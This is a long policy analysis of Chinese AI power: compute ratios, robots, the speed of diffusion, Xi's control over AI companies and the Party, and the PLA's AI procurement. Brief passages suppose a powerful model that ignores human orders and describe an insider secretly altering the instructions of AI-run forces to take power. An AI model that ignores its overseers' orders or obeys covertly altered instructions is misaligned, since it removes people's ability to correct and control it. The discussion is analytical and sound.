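Anthropic calls Chinese talent "world-class" and holds that a lack of compute, not ability, limits China's developers. In its view, better algorithms multiply compute but cannot replace it. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has 11, and a Chinese researcher finds a way to train the same model with half as many chips. China now has the equivalent of two units. Once American companies learn the method, they have the equivalent of 22. Talent can therefore keep a country close to the frontier, but the ratio returns to 11 to 1 as soon as its ideas spread.

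### A toy model

A simple formula shows how much depends on whether other inputs can take the place of chips. Let a country's output from AI be

Y = Cᵃ × X¹⁻ᵃ,

where C is compute, X is everything else, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much compute matters. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. Set both American inputs at 1, and give China one eleventh of the compute, the ratio in the study that Anthropic cites. To match American output, China needs

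X = 11^(a/(1 − a)).

| Importance of compute (a) | Other inputs China needs to match the United States | China's output if its other inputs are 2.3 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.8 times as large | 87 percent of the American level |
| 0.5 | 11 times | 46 percent |
| 0.7 | About 270 times | 24 percent |

The last column uses China's 2.3-to-1 advantage in electricity as a stand-in for everything else. This is generous to China, because its advantage in manufacturing is smaller and it has fewer leading researchers. When a is 0.3, China nearly catches up. When a is 0.7, no realistic number of power plants, factories or graduates would close the gap.

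Nobody has measured *a*, and it surely differs from task to task. It is high for training a frontier model, which takes mostly compute, and low for making better cars with the help of a decent model, which takes mostly factories and engineers. China could therefore be well behind in training frontier models and level or ahead in making cars.

Chinese models are only about six months behind despite the shortage of chips. This doesn't establish a low value for training too, because their developers have also copied American methods and distilled American models, and the formula doesn't account for either.

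The formula also overestimates China because it treats any input as a replacement for any other. By that logic, a country with enough electricity could train a frontier model on a handful of chips. Anthropic goes to the opposite extreme when it writes that talent, data and algorithms are each "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient". That is true below some minimum amount of compute, but Chinese developers evidently have more than that.

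### Factories and robots

China's share of world manufacturing has more than tripled since 2004, while the American share has fallen from 22 to about 17 percent, according to World Bank data reported in *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing* (Aris, 2026). The United Nations Industrial Development Organization expects the American share to drop to 11 percent by 2030, according to ITIF (2025), a Washington technology policy think tank. However, the United States and its allies in the eurozone and Japan together account for about 37 percent of world manufacturing, against China's 28 percent, although they don't act as one economy.

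The difference in robots is larger. Factories worldwide installed 603,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59 percent of them in China, according to figures from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, reported in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (Popa, 2026). Chinese brands supplied 55 percent of the robots installed in China. American factories installed 38,000 robots, according to IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). China's lead partly reflects the size of its workforce. South Korea, Singapore and Germany have the most robots per factory worker, according to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026).

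Most industrial robots are mechanical arms that repeat one movement and need little intelligence. Humanoid robots are supposed to be more flexible, and China dominates that market too. But two counts for the first half of 2026 differ on how buyers use them.

| | IDC | TechNode |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids shipped | Nearly 25,000 | About 19,100 |
| Chinese makers' share | 95 percent | More than 97 percent |
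| Where they went | 69 percent to labs, classrooms, exhibitions and government data centers | More than 70 percent to industrial and commercial uses |

The first count is from the market research firm IDC, as reported in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). The second is from TechNode (2026), a news site that covers Chinese technology. The counts may differ partly because a robot that greets visitors at a trade show could be classed as either an exhibit or a commercial use.

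Other evidence supports IDC's less impressive picture. *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan Ho-Him, June 2026) quotes the technology analyst Samm Sacks, who said most humanoids were still performative and coped badly with messy surroundings. Many of the orders in 2025 came from state-owned companies, and the Chinese government warned of a bubble. By some measures, American developers are ahead in the AI that controls such robots, while China leads in hardware, mass production and collecting training data.

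### Who could turn AI into physical power?

These factories and robots would not help China train a better language model soon, but they could matter once AI is good enough to design new products. An AI system might design a better battery or drone in a day, but somebody still has to find the materials, build the production line and make a million of them. If China and the United States had equally good AI, the country with more factories, suppliers and technicians could build more of what the AI designed. Its factories would also produce more data about physical work, which could improve its robots, and the robots could help build more factories.

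Amodei made a version of this argument in a January 2025 essay quoted by ChinAI. He wrote that China could use its industrial base and its focus on military applications to take a commanding lead, "not just for AI but for everything", even if its AI were no better than America's. The military part of his argument depends on how well the PLA absorbs civilian technology.

The argument is strong if the two countries' AI is about equal. It is weaker if China is far behind, because much better American AI might design better robots and automate factories that the United States doesn't have yet. The argument also depends on robots that can do many kinds of work, which neither country has. Robots that rely on large AI models would need their own chips or a connection to a data center, so a country with millions of them would need more compute.

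### How fast would AI spread?

Jeffrey Ding thinks that people who expect AI to transform national power within a few years have misread history. For his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he studied the spread of more than ten general-purpose technologies, meaning those like electricity that have uses throughout an economy. Each took a long time to spread. Electricity changed armies over several decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics, and much less through spectacular new weapons.

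Ding also argues that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is worse at spreading technology through its economy than one would expect from its leading companies. His main example is cloud computing, in which businesses rent computing power and software over the internet. Alibaba is one of the world's large cloud providers, but Chinese businesses use the cloud at half the American rate. This matters for AI because many businesses get their AI through the cloud.

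AI may, however, spread faster than electricity did. A factory owner who wanted electric motors had to rewire the building and rearrange the machines, while an office that already has computers can start using a chatbot the same day. AI might also do some of the reorganizing itself. Ding accepts that AI could be different, especially if it speeds up its own development. But he points to three engineers at OpenAI who tried to build software without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written work, and they had to redefine their jobs around supervising AI agents. If specialists at a leading AI company needed such changes, he argues, a whole economy will need far more time. One reader of his newsletter called it an analytical mistake to give only one sentence to the possibility that AI will improve massively within a short time.

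The robot figures published in 2026 support Ding's view that technology spreads slowly, but not his view that China is bad at spreading it. IFR's president credits China's success to a national strategy that began ten years ago, so even a determined government with a huge manufacturing sector needed about a decade. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) reports that China now has a stock of around 2 million robots, about 4.5 times as many as Japan, which ranks second. That is hard to reconcile with a general inability to spread technology. China seems to do it well when the buyers are manufacturers and the product is a machine.

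Most new humanoids still go to labs, classrooms, exhibitions and government data centers, but by IDC's count that share fell from 83.8 percent to 69 percent in a year. If that trend continues, most new humanoids could have ordinary jobs within two years, though they might not do them well.

The evidence on software is thinner. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary on the news site ChinaTechNews, lists among America's main weaknesses in AI that its businesses adopt the technology more slowly than Chinese ones. The cloud figures suggest that Chinese businesses are slower. Beijing's adoption targets don't settle the matter, because a company can meet them with tools its staff rarely use. Ding's deficit may well persist in offices even though it does not exist in factories.

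Scarce chips will also slow the spread of AI in China. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so with one eleventh of the compute it would have about one forty-fifth as much per person. Small models that run on phones or inside machines would ease the shortage, and they suit factories better than research or long office projects.

The timetable therefore matters more than the size of China's advantages. If AI becomes decisive within three years, most of the robots and factories that could use it will not exist yet, and the country with the most chips will have the advantage. If that takes ten years or more, as Ding expects, China's electricity and manufacturing will matter much more.

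## Would Xi Jinping or the Party's institutions control Chinese AI?

Xi Jinping could probably take over any AI system in China that he knew about. Companies have little legal basis for refusing the Party, and by 2022 he had removed every senior colleague who might have limited his authority. But he would still need officials to tell him what the system could do and engineers to run it, which would give both groups some influence over him.

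If Xi alone controlled a decisive AI system, he could use it without persuading anyone, and nobody could easily correct his mistakes. He is 73, so a struggle to succeed him could turn into a fight over the AI. A committee would act more slowly because its members could object or warn one another, but it would outlast any one of them. If control were spread across a bureaucracy, agencies might hide the system from each other or use it for their own ends.

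### The case for one-man rule

After Mao Zedong died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping and his colleagues tried to stop any leader from gathering as much power as Mao had. According to *China in Xi's "New Era"* (2018), they introduced term limits and a mandatory retirement age, held regular meetings of Party bodies and gave more authority to government agencies. Many scholars came to believe that these practices had become firm institutions. *Balances, Norms and Institutions* disputes that belief and quotes an example of it. Before Xi took power, the political scientist Milan Svolik wrote that Xi would be expected to serve no more than two five-year terms.

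Xi is now in his third term, and most observers expect him to get a fourth in 2027. In 2018 he removed the presidential term limit from the state constitution. *The Dictator's Dilemma toward the 21st Party Congress* (Wu, 2025) describes how Xi also bent the retirement rules. By custom, Politburo members aged 68 or older at a Party congress retired, and younger ones could stay. In 2022 Xi kept the diplomat Wang Yi at 69 and General Zhang Youxia at 72, but forced out Premier Li Keqiang, who was young enough to remain.

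Xi also led the group that vetted candidates for the current Central Committee. It sent 45 teams to provinces, ministries and state companies, and each provincial team interviewed more than 1,400 people on average. But Xi has since purged many of the committee's members. Chen Gang of the National University of Singapore estimates that the Party has expelled about a fifth of the full members (Loo, 2026, *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*). Only 162 full members attended the October meeting, according to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026).

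Wu thinks Xi's power causes some of this disloyalty. When the Party had fixed rules, an official who missed a promotion could blame his age. Now he can only blame Xi, who therefore has more reason to distrust him. On this account, the purges show both strength and insecurity.

In *Plotting the Course to Xi's Fourth Term*, Czin (2025) divided Xi's allies into an inner circle, whom Xi had known for decades, and more recent protégés, whom he could discard. Czin argued that the fall of inner-circle members would be a better sign that Xi was losing control. He included Zhang Youxia in the inner circle, and Zhang fell about five months later. But the Jamestown Foundation's *Late Stalinism in Beijing* interprets Zhang's fall as the removal of one of the last sources of authority independent of Xi. The foundation's interpretation seems more likely so far, since the Central Committee endorsed 33 more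 expulsions in October and nobody has openly challenged Xi. The foundation does warn that the purges could provoke a backlash.

### What Xi still needs other people for

Xi delegates a lot to people he trusts. According to Czin, Premier Li Qiang has more authority over the economy than his predecessor, and Wang Yi is the most powerful foreign-policy official in a generation. Delegation limits what Xi does day to day, but it is a weak check on him because he can take the authority back.

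Xi's dependence on others for information is harder to escape. The political scientist Tyler Jost found that China is most likely to miscalculate in a crisis when its institutions distort or block what diplomats, soldiers and spies tell the leader. *Foreign Relations and Security*, a reading guide from Harvard's Fairbank Center, recommends Jost's work as a challenge to explanations that blame everything on a "personalist dictator".

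Getting orders carried out is also a problem. Anthony Saich of Harvard told Loo that local officials often "feign compliance or remain passive". Jean Christopher Mittelstaedt of the University of Zurich added that officials face punishment both for mistakes and for doing nothing, so they document everything and report the numbers their superiors want. For the same reason, an official responsible for AI might exaggerate a local company's progress or hide an accident.

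The Party congress in the second half of 2027 will test how much Xi still has to bargain with his colleagues. The congress itself is largely ceremonial, and the real contest is over nominations beforehand. Wu expects about 45 percent of the next Central Committee's full members to be new. If Xi enforced the old retirement age for everyone else, Ding Xuexiang would be the only other member of the Standing Committee to stay. Xi would then have to work with younger officials he knows less well. However, outsiders can't see these negotiations, so there is little direct evidence that his colleagues can win concessions from him.

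Xi still had no heir when the October meeting closed, according to Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026). The Asia Society's *Xi Jinping's Succession Dilemma* expects him to rule until he dies. By Czin's account, every heir apparent in the People's Republic except Xi and his predecessor, Hu Jintao, has ended up dead, purged, arrested or sidelined. Jost and Mattingly (2025), in *After Xi*, write that rumors of coup attempts and tanks on the streets circulated in Beijing even when Xi took over from Hu.

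The evidence favors the view that Xi personally controls appointments and major decisions. The Party's institutions have more influence over what he learns and whether officials carry out his orders, and their influence could be greatest after he dies.

### Who controls what in AI

No single agency runs Chinese AI. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* mapped the main bodies in mid-2026 and found that government ministries issue most of the rules, but Party bodies hold the real political power.

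| Body | What it controls | Senior leaders above it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Registration of AI models and tests before deployment | Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Coordination between ministries, the AI+ plan and the national computing network | Li Qiang, Ding Xuexiang and He Lifeng |
| Central Science and Technology Commission, with the science ministry as its office | State laboratories, large research projects and research funds | Ding Xuexiang |
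| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial uses, technical standards and some testing | Zhang Guoqing |
| Ministry of State Security | Foreign intelligence and some testing for software flaws | Chen Wenqing |
| Provincial and city governments | Local innovation zones and central technology targets | Provincial Party secretaries |

Xi used to chair the commission that oversees the internet regulator but has handed it to Cai. He also gave the science commission to Ding. Zheng, in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*, took this as a sign that Xi was delegating. IGCC (2025), a University of California research institute, describes the science commission as part of the regime's tighter control of science. Both can be right, since the Party could take power from the ministries while Xi let a trusted colleague use it.

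China's Central Science and Technology Commission may matter less for AI than its name suggests. Goodrich (2024), in *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission*, found that it approved laboratories and chose regional science centers, but he found almost no public reference to its work on AI. He thought the commission was almost certainly involved in AI privately.

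The strongest models belong to companies, so the state's power over AI depends largely on its power over them.

### How officials direct the companies

The Party has organizations inside private firms, and the state sometimes holds golden shares in them. Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai call the result "party-state capitalism", in which the Party rewards political loyalty and embeds itself more deeply in business. Officials can also use laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, which the Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* places at the center of the system for governing technology. Companies have to register their models. Police forces and courts are also important customers for AI.

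Cheng and Lim (2025) argue in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* that the relationship between the state and private companies is less top-down than most accounts suggest. Events after 2022 partly support their view. The government had been cracking down on technology companies for about two years when ChatGPT showed that China was far behind the United States in AI. Sheehan writes that China's leaders then reconsidered the balance between controlling companies and helping them grow. The companies had gained some influence because the state needed them.

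But officials have usually prevailed when they have confronted a company directly. They made Meta undo its purchase of Manus, and The Straits Times reports that they investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that moved abroad had broken export laws. They also held back Nvidia chips that Chinese customers could have used.

Travel limits give officials power over individuals. Since early 2026, some leading AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed permission to leave China. By September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives needed it too, even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. Bloomberg's sources did not describe a blanket ban. Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) describes new rules that same month that allowed the government to stop citizens from leaving if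 it considered them a threat to technology security.

The export controls that Beijing proposed on October 16 show how companies comply. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan Ho-Him, 2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. It could also restrict models with at least 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max.

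The public could comment on the proposed limits until November 15, but on October 22 an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered to release models openly and license them abroad. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), the limits would not apply to foreigners using Chinese models online. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that the account also reassured companies that they could continue selling "as usual". Registering early did the two companies little harm, so their compliance doesn't show how they would respond to an order that threatened their business.

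Companies also do things officials may not want and wait to see if anyone notices. The Ukrainian site InternetUA reported that in September the internet regulator was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of China's most prominent developers, had passed their users' queries to Claude, a model made by their American competitor Anthropic. Chinese companies also kept training models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia while the leadership pressed them to use domestic hardware.

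These cases mostly support the premise that nobody in China can openly stop the Party from using AI, but they give less support to the idea that the Party always knows what its companies are doing.

### If a Chinese company built a decisive model

Suppose a private company in Hangzhou trained a model far ahead of anything in the United States. The engineers would know first, probably along with a few executives. The company's Party secretary might also know, especially if he was a senior manager. The regulator might not, because it tests models before deployment and the company could keep using the model internally instead of deploying it.

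A rule on reporting software flaws might alert the government sooner. Anthropic assumes that the Party would have had first access to a Chinese equivalent of the company's Mythos Preview model, and Jeffrey Ding concedes in ChinAI that the rule gives this assumption "some validity". But he cites a study that found the rule unclear about who must report flaws and which flaws are serious enough to report, and that raised doubts about whether the industry ministry could handle all the reports. A list of flaws also might not reveal how powerful the model that found them was.

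Someone in government would then have to recognize what the company had built. The internet regulator has mostly tested models for political content, though in the past two years it has paid more attention to cyberattacks and other dangers. The Ministry of State Security might understand a model's hacking abilities sooner. Its officials would have to decide whether to tell Xi immediately, and whoever told him could influence how he saw the discovery.

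Once Xi knew about the model and wanted it, the state could act quickly. Police could occupy the company's offices and data center, and border officials could stop its engineers from leaving. Copying the weights would be fairly easy, but running the model for millions of tasks would be much harder because the state would need to collect chips from other companies. The planning agency would be a natural choice to do this, since it already works on the national computing network.

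Seizing the model would be more complicated if the company had trained it in Malaysia. Chinese police have no authority there, and the Malaysian or American government might reach the servers first. Beijing would have to make the company send the weights to China before anyone else intervened.

An executive who openly refused would probably lose his job or his freedom. Secret resistance would be more likely to work. Engineers could understate what the model can do or leave out details needed to improve it. One of them could also publish the weights. That would carry enormous personal risk, but it would probably end any chance of a Chinese monopoly.

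Resistance could also come from inside the government. Two ministries might each want custody of the model, or members of the Standing Committee might insist on controlling it together. The Party constitution's ban on one-man decisions would support the committee members. But most of them owe their careers to Xi, and he could promote people who agreed with him.

Xi would therefore probably end up in control, with a small group of engineers and security officials operating the model for him. The hardest thing to predict is how long the company could use the model before he found out. A few weeks might not matter much with today's models. But if AI were speeding up its own development, the company could become much stronger in that time, and its founders might have more power than the officials sent to arrest them.

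### How AI could change power inside the Party

Xi has long been unable to tell whether officials are obeying him, and advanced AI could solve that problem. His last round of vetting took dozens of teams and many thousands of interviews. An AI system could read officials' reports every day and compare them with tax records, spending and satellite images. It could also do some of the work of the people he has purged.

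Such a system would still depend on accurate data. Officials who already write reports to please their superiors would learn to tailor them to the software. If the tax records were false as well, Xi would get the same misleading information faster, and he might trust it more because it came from a machine.

Xi would also depend on whoever chose the model, wrote its instructions and repaired it. That person could remove a friend's name from a list of suspects or add a rival's. A leader can compare reports from two competing ministries, but the comparison is much less useful if both use the same AI. Xi could pay for separate systems, but that would divide China's scarce chips. He would also need loyal, competent people to check the systems. The Asia Society's *How Will the Next Generation of Chinese Leaders Reconcile Effective Governance* argues that he has moved sharply away from the earlier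 practice of promoting officials for both qualities.

Succession makes this dependence more dangerous. If a system obeyed only Xi, its operators might be able to choose the next leader when he died, or take power themselves. He could avoid that by sharing control with a successor while he was alive, but this would create a rival, and he has so far refused to name a successor.

The Party also has reason to fear AI that nobody can control. At the World Economic Forum in 2025, Ding Xuexiang called reckless competition between countries a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists his warning as evidence that China is willing to cooperate. MIRI is an American nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for encouraging statements. But two organizations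 under China's internet regulator also addressed the problem at home last year, in a framework that gives significant attention to humans losing control of AI.

For the Party, "control" means more than making AI obey its users. A chatbot that accurately describes the Tiananmen killings may be doing what its user wants, but the Party would consider it a failure. A powerful model that ignored human orders would be much worse, because the purges and threats to family that the Party uses to control people would not work on it.

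This fear could make China's leaders more cautious about decisive AI, because losing control of it would directly threaten regime security. It could also make them hurry if they thought the United States was about to build it first. By October, according to Chan Ho-Him, the two governments had made progress on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

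## What part would the People's Liberation Army play?

Xi could send police to take an AI model from a company, but he would need the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to use it against another country's forces. Its officers could carry out his order, resist it, or use the model to try to seize power themselves. His purges have made open resistance less likely, but have probably also made the PLA worse at complex operations. An army run by AI would need fewer officers, which would leave fewer people able to refuse a reckless order but would also reduce the number of allies someone needed to stage a coup.

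### How the Party commands the army

The Party controls the PLA through two parallel career tracks. Commanders handle training and fighting, and political commissars, usually of the same rank, work beside them to ensure loyalty to the Party. The army also has its own discipline inspectors. At the top, the Central Military Commission works under a "Chairman Responsibility System", which Xi has used to claim the right to make every military decision.

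In practice Xi left a lot to the generals. Saunders's *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges* describes a tacit bargain dating back to Deng Xiaoping, in which the army stayed loyal and the Party let it run military affairs. The army also policed itself, because its commissars and inspectors were soldiers. Xi couldn't watch everyone, so he relied on a few senior generals he trusted. Saunders suspects that Xi lost faith in this arrangement after corruption scandals in weapons development and in the Rocket Force, which controls China's nuclear missiles.

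### What the purges have left

In early 2023 the commission had seven members. Xi has since removed five of them.

| Member in early 2023 | Role | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | Still in office |
| Zhang Youxia | Senior vice chairman | Investigated from January 2026, expelled from the Party in September |
| He Weidong | Vice chairman | Purged by March 2025 |
| Li Shangfu | Defense minister | Removed in 2023 |
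| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations | Investigated and expelled with Zhang Youxia |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work, including officers' political files | Purged in November 2024 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of discipline inspection | Vice chairman since late 2025 |

The removal of Zhang Youxia and Liu took most of 2026. The national legislature dismissed them from their state posts on August 28, according to Caixin's *China Removes Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli From Top Military Posts* (2026). On September 21 the authorities announced their expulsion for disloyalty and corruption, according to Ruberry's *Xi purges top generals for ‘disloyalty’* (2026). On October 29 Zhang Shengmin joined the Politburo, which until then had no member from the PLA. He has spent his career as a political commissar, so nobody on the commission has risen through operational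 command.

James Char, a specialist on the Chinese military quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026), does not expect Xi to fill the commission's vacant seats before the Party congress in late 2027.

The purges extend far beyond the commission. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) counted 36 generals and lieutenant generals whom Xi had officially purged since 2022. Another 65 had missed important meetings or otherwise disappeared from view, which often means an investigation. Together these officers had held about half of the PLA's senior posts. Of the 35 officers Xi himself had promoted to full general or admiral from 2020 onward, 29 were later purged or possibly purged.

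Routine operations continued in 2025, and Chinese military activity increased around Taiwan, near Japan and in the South China Sea, but larger operations seem to have suffered. In 2024 the PLA started big exercises around Taiwan within four days of events that angered Beijing. In April 2025 it took 19 days to start one and did not announce the exercise's name until the second day. Exercises with Russia fell from 14 to six. Lin and colleagues think the loss of senior planners probably contributed to both changes.

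Xi has begun to rebuild the PLA's leadership. According to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026), new full generals had taken over key commands by August, but acting or unconfirmed officers seemed to hold many other senior posts. Saunders thinks the PLA may become more capable over the medium term because younger officers are better educated and have more experience of joint operations.

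### What "intelligentized" warfare means

The PLA's term for fighting with AI is "intelligentized" warfare. Its planners describe three stages of modernization: acquiring machines, connecting them through networks, and using AI to interpret the data. They also think of an enemy force as a system. The PLA could defeat a fleet without sinking every ship if it disabled the sensors, communications and headquarters that let the ships fight together. AI would search the data from satellites, radar and drones for these weak points and help commanders strike them quickly.

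For now the PLA is preparing mainly for a regional war. The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025) says the PLA's main focus is the line of islands from Japan to the Malay Peninsula. One of the PLA's goals for 2027 is to be able to win a "strategic decisive victory" over Taiwan. The Pentagon also expects China to keep building toward a military that can operate worldwide.

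### What the army has asked for

The most detailed public evidence comes from the PLA's own procurement requests. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 for *China’s Military AI Wish List*. Reuters reviewed hundreds of tenders, patents and research papers in October 2025.

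| Use | What the PLA requested or its suppliers presented | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Command support | Software to predict political events and help choose targets | Unknown |
| Battle planning | A DeepSeek-based system from a university in Xi'an, said to assess 10,000 scenarios in 48 seconds | Reuters could not verify the speed |
| Drone swarms | A system to control more than 80 aircraft at once, over 200 miles away | Unknown |
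| Ground vehicles | The P60, a DeepSeek-powered support vehicle from the state arms maker Norinco | Norinco unveiled it in February 2025 |
| Cyber operations | Tools to find back doors, trap intruders and test encryption | Unknown, and some may not use AI |
| Internal security | Software to scan thousands of people's online activity, possibly including soldiers' | Unknown |

These requests are better evidence of what the PLA wants than of what it has. None was for a major weapons system. Most had small budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was paying for experiments and expected some to fail. Classified projects, which probably include the most important ones, do not appear.

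DeepSeek plays a part, but it is easy to exaggerate. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek's models and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens that mentioned DeepSeek over six months, a small number for a procurement site that posts around 25,000 notices a day. PLA researchers like DeepSeek's models because they can run on Chinese chips and need less computing power. The PLA could download the models without DeepSeek's help, so the tenders do not show how closely the two work together.

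### Does military-civil fusion work?

The policy of military-civil fusion is supposed to bring civilian technology like this into the army. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* analyzed 2,857 notices of AI contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. Among organizations that won at least two, companies from outside the traditional defense industry, two-thirds of them founded after 2010, won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutes. But CSET classed 11 of the top 15 winners as state-owned companies or research institutes tied to the military.

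In research previewed in ChinAI this May, Jeffrey Ding finds that China "lags significantly" behind the United States in efficiently sharing technology, facilities and staff between its army and its industry. He adds that the US military probably leads the world in using private companies to adopt cloud computing. The procurement records are compatible with his finding, since an army can sign contracts with hundreds of new companies and still make poor use of what they deliver. Many PLA procurement requests require bidders to have operated for at least three years, which shuts out the newest start-ups.

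The American military has also moved quickly to adopt AI. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform to give millions of its staff access to commercial AI models, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). Early users gave it mixed reviews. Probasco and colleagues still warn that having the best models does not guarantee that the American military will deploy AI better than the PLA.

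### Chinese officers' doubts

PLA researchers have published many of the same doubts that a foreign skeptic might raise. The Jamestown Foundation describes several from papers about DeepSeek:

- **Testing.** Some trials used samples too small to support firm conclusions, and results were hard to reproduce when the network was under strain.
- **Judgment.** One model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively.
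- **Trust.** Officers may not be able to tell how a model reached a decision, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for a mistaken attack.
- **Data.** Parts of the software are open source, so some analysts worry about leaks and enemy tampering.

China last fought a war in 1979, against Vietnam. Zhang Youxia was the most senior officer who had seen combat there. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research center, says that this year's purge removed the last senior officers with experience of that war. The PLA therefore has few people who can recognize when a simulated battle is unrealistic, and no recent combat data of its own to train or test a model.

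Inexperience also makes AI more attractive to the PLA. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA hopes decision software will compensate for officers whose judgment it does not trust. But those officers would still have to notice when the software was wrong, and if they were too inexperienced to plan an operation well, they might not be able to recognize a bad plan and overrule it.

### Weeks or years?

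Anthropic claims that a government could field a new AI capability "in weeks, not years", and gives autonomous targeting, finding software flaws and coordinating swarms as examples. Ding points out that Anthropic's source is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where some development and testing cycles have shrunk to weeks. Ukraine's engineers learn from combat every day, while the PLA has to rely on exercises. Ding also thinks that reports from Ukraine have exaggerated AI's role in drones.

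The claim is most convincing for cyber operations. A model that finds software flaws needs computers and skilled operators, but no new factory. A better model could also help hackers who are already inside a target's network, and might do so within days. The Pentagon says that a Chinese campaign, Volt Typhoon, had penetrated critical American infrastructure by 2024.

Norinco presented its P60 only weeks after DeepSeek's R1 came out, but a manufacturer can add a language model to an existing vehicle for a demonstration long before soldiers can depend on it. The PLA's own requests are a better guide to the timetable for vehicles. Even its fast experiments usually had three to six months to produce something, and a successful prototype would still need testing, mass production and trained crews.

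A drone swarm would take longer still. The aircraft have to keep communicating while an enemy jams their signals, and commanders have to fit them into plans with ships, missiles and troops. The PLA could improve the drones' software in weeks if it already had thousands of suitable ones, but building them and learning to use them would more realistically take years. Anthropic's claim is therefore plausible for software that runs on equipment the PLA already has, but not for a new kind of army.

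### An obedient instrument

The purges are good evidence that Xi can command obedience. He removed the leaders of nearly every part of the armed forces, including a general whose father was a close friend of Xi's father, and no unit is known to have fought back. The PLA would probably carry out an order to launch a cyberattack or surround Taiwan with ships.

An obedient army can still mislead its commander. Rocket Force officers presided over years of corrupt purchasing before Xi acted, and the navy has had similar problems. Using machines might not end this corruption, because the people buying them could still take bribes. A general could report that 10,000 drones were ready when half of them didn't work, and Xi might not find out until a war.

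AI-run forces that worked as designed would not desert or refuse orders. Xi could also use AI to watch the remaining officers, and the PLA has already asked for software that scores its network users by the risk they pose.

### A brake on a risky order

Chinese officers have refused orders before. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian would not lead the 38th Army into Beijing against the Tiananmen protesters. The Party replaced him, sent his troops in without him, and imprisoned him. His refusal did not stop the operation, and an officer who refused today would have fewer senior officers who could support him.

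Officers are more likely to slow a war by saying that the army isn't ready. Saunders expects the purges to harm the PLA's ability to carry out something as complex as an invasion of Taiwan, which gives Xi a reason to wait. But the purges also leave fewer experienced people who could tell him the army isn't ready, and those who remain may hesitate to do so after seeing what happened to Zhang Youxia.

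An honest AI system that predicted heavy losses might restrain Xi better than a general who fears him, but the system's developers would be under the same pressure to please him.

Autonomous weapons would weaken this check further, since a drone cannot refuse an order as Xu did. Chinese defense leaders have publicly promised to keep humans in control of weapons, according to Reuters. The value of that promise depends on how many humans must approve strikes. Thousands of officers who each approve a few could still obstruct an illegal or reckless campaign, but a single operator in Beijing who approved all of them could easily be replaced for refusing.

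### An independent contender for power

The PLA has the weapons to overthrow China's leaders, and the official charges against Zhang Youxia suggest that Xi worries about this. The army's newspaper accused Zhang and Liu of having "seriously trampled on and undermined" Xi's authority as chairman. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, interprets the charges as accusations of faction-building. The charges come from the side that won, and nobody has published evidence of a coup plot.

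A coup looks unlikely while Xi is healthy, because he has broken up the networks a plotter would need. Saunders warns that constant purges could change this if frightened generals decided that removing Xi was safer than waiting to be purged. The danger would probably increase when Xi dies. A successor would know fewer generals and might have to give the army back some of its independence.

AI could make a coup either much harder or much easier. Today a plotter has to recruit commanders, and any of them might inform on him. If machines did most of the fighting and obeyed only Xi, there would be few useful commanders to recruit. But MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that an insider could secretly change the machines' instructions. That insider would not need to recruit any commanders.

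Xi could reduce this risk by requiring several people to approve any major order or software update. He could also divide the forces among separate AI systems, or have the civilian security ministries monitor the army's networks, an option Saunders lists. Each safeguard against a coup would reduce his control, because anyone whose approval he needed could refuse to approve an attack on Taiwan. If he kept sole control, nobody in the army could stop him, and anyone who stole his access would command the whole army.

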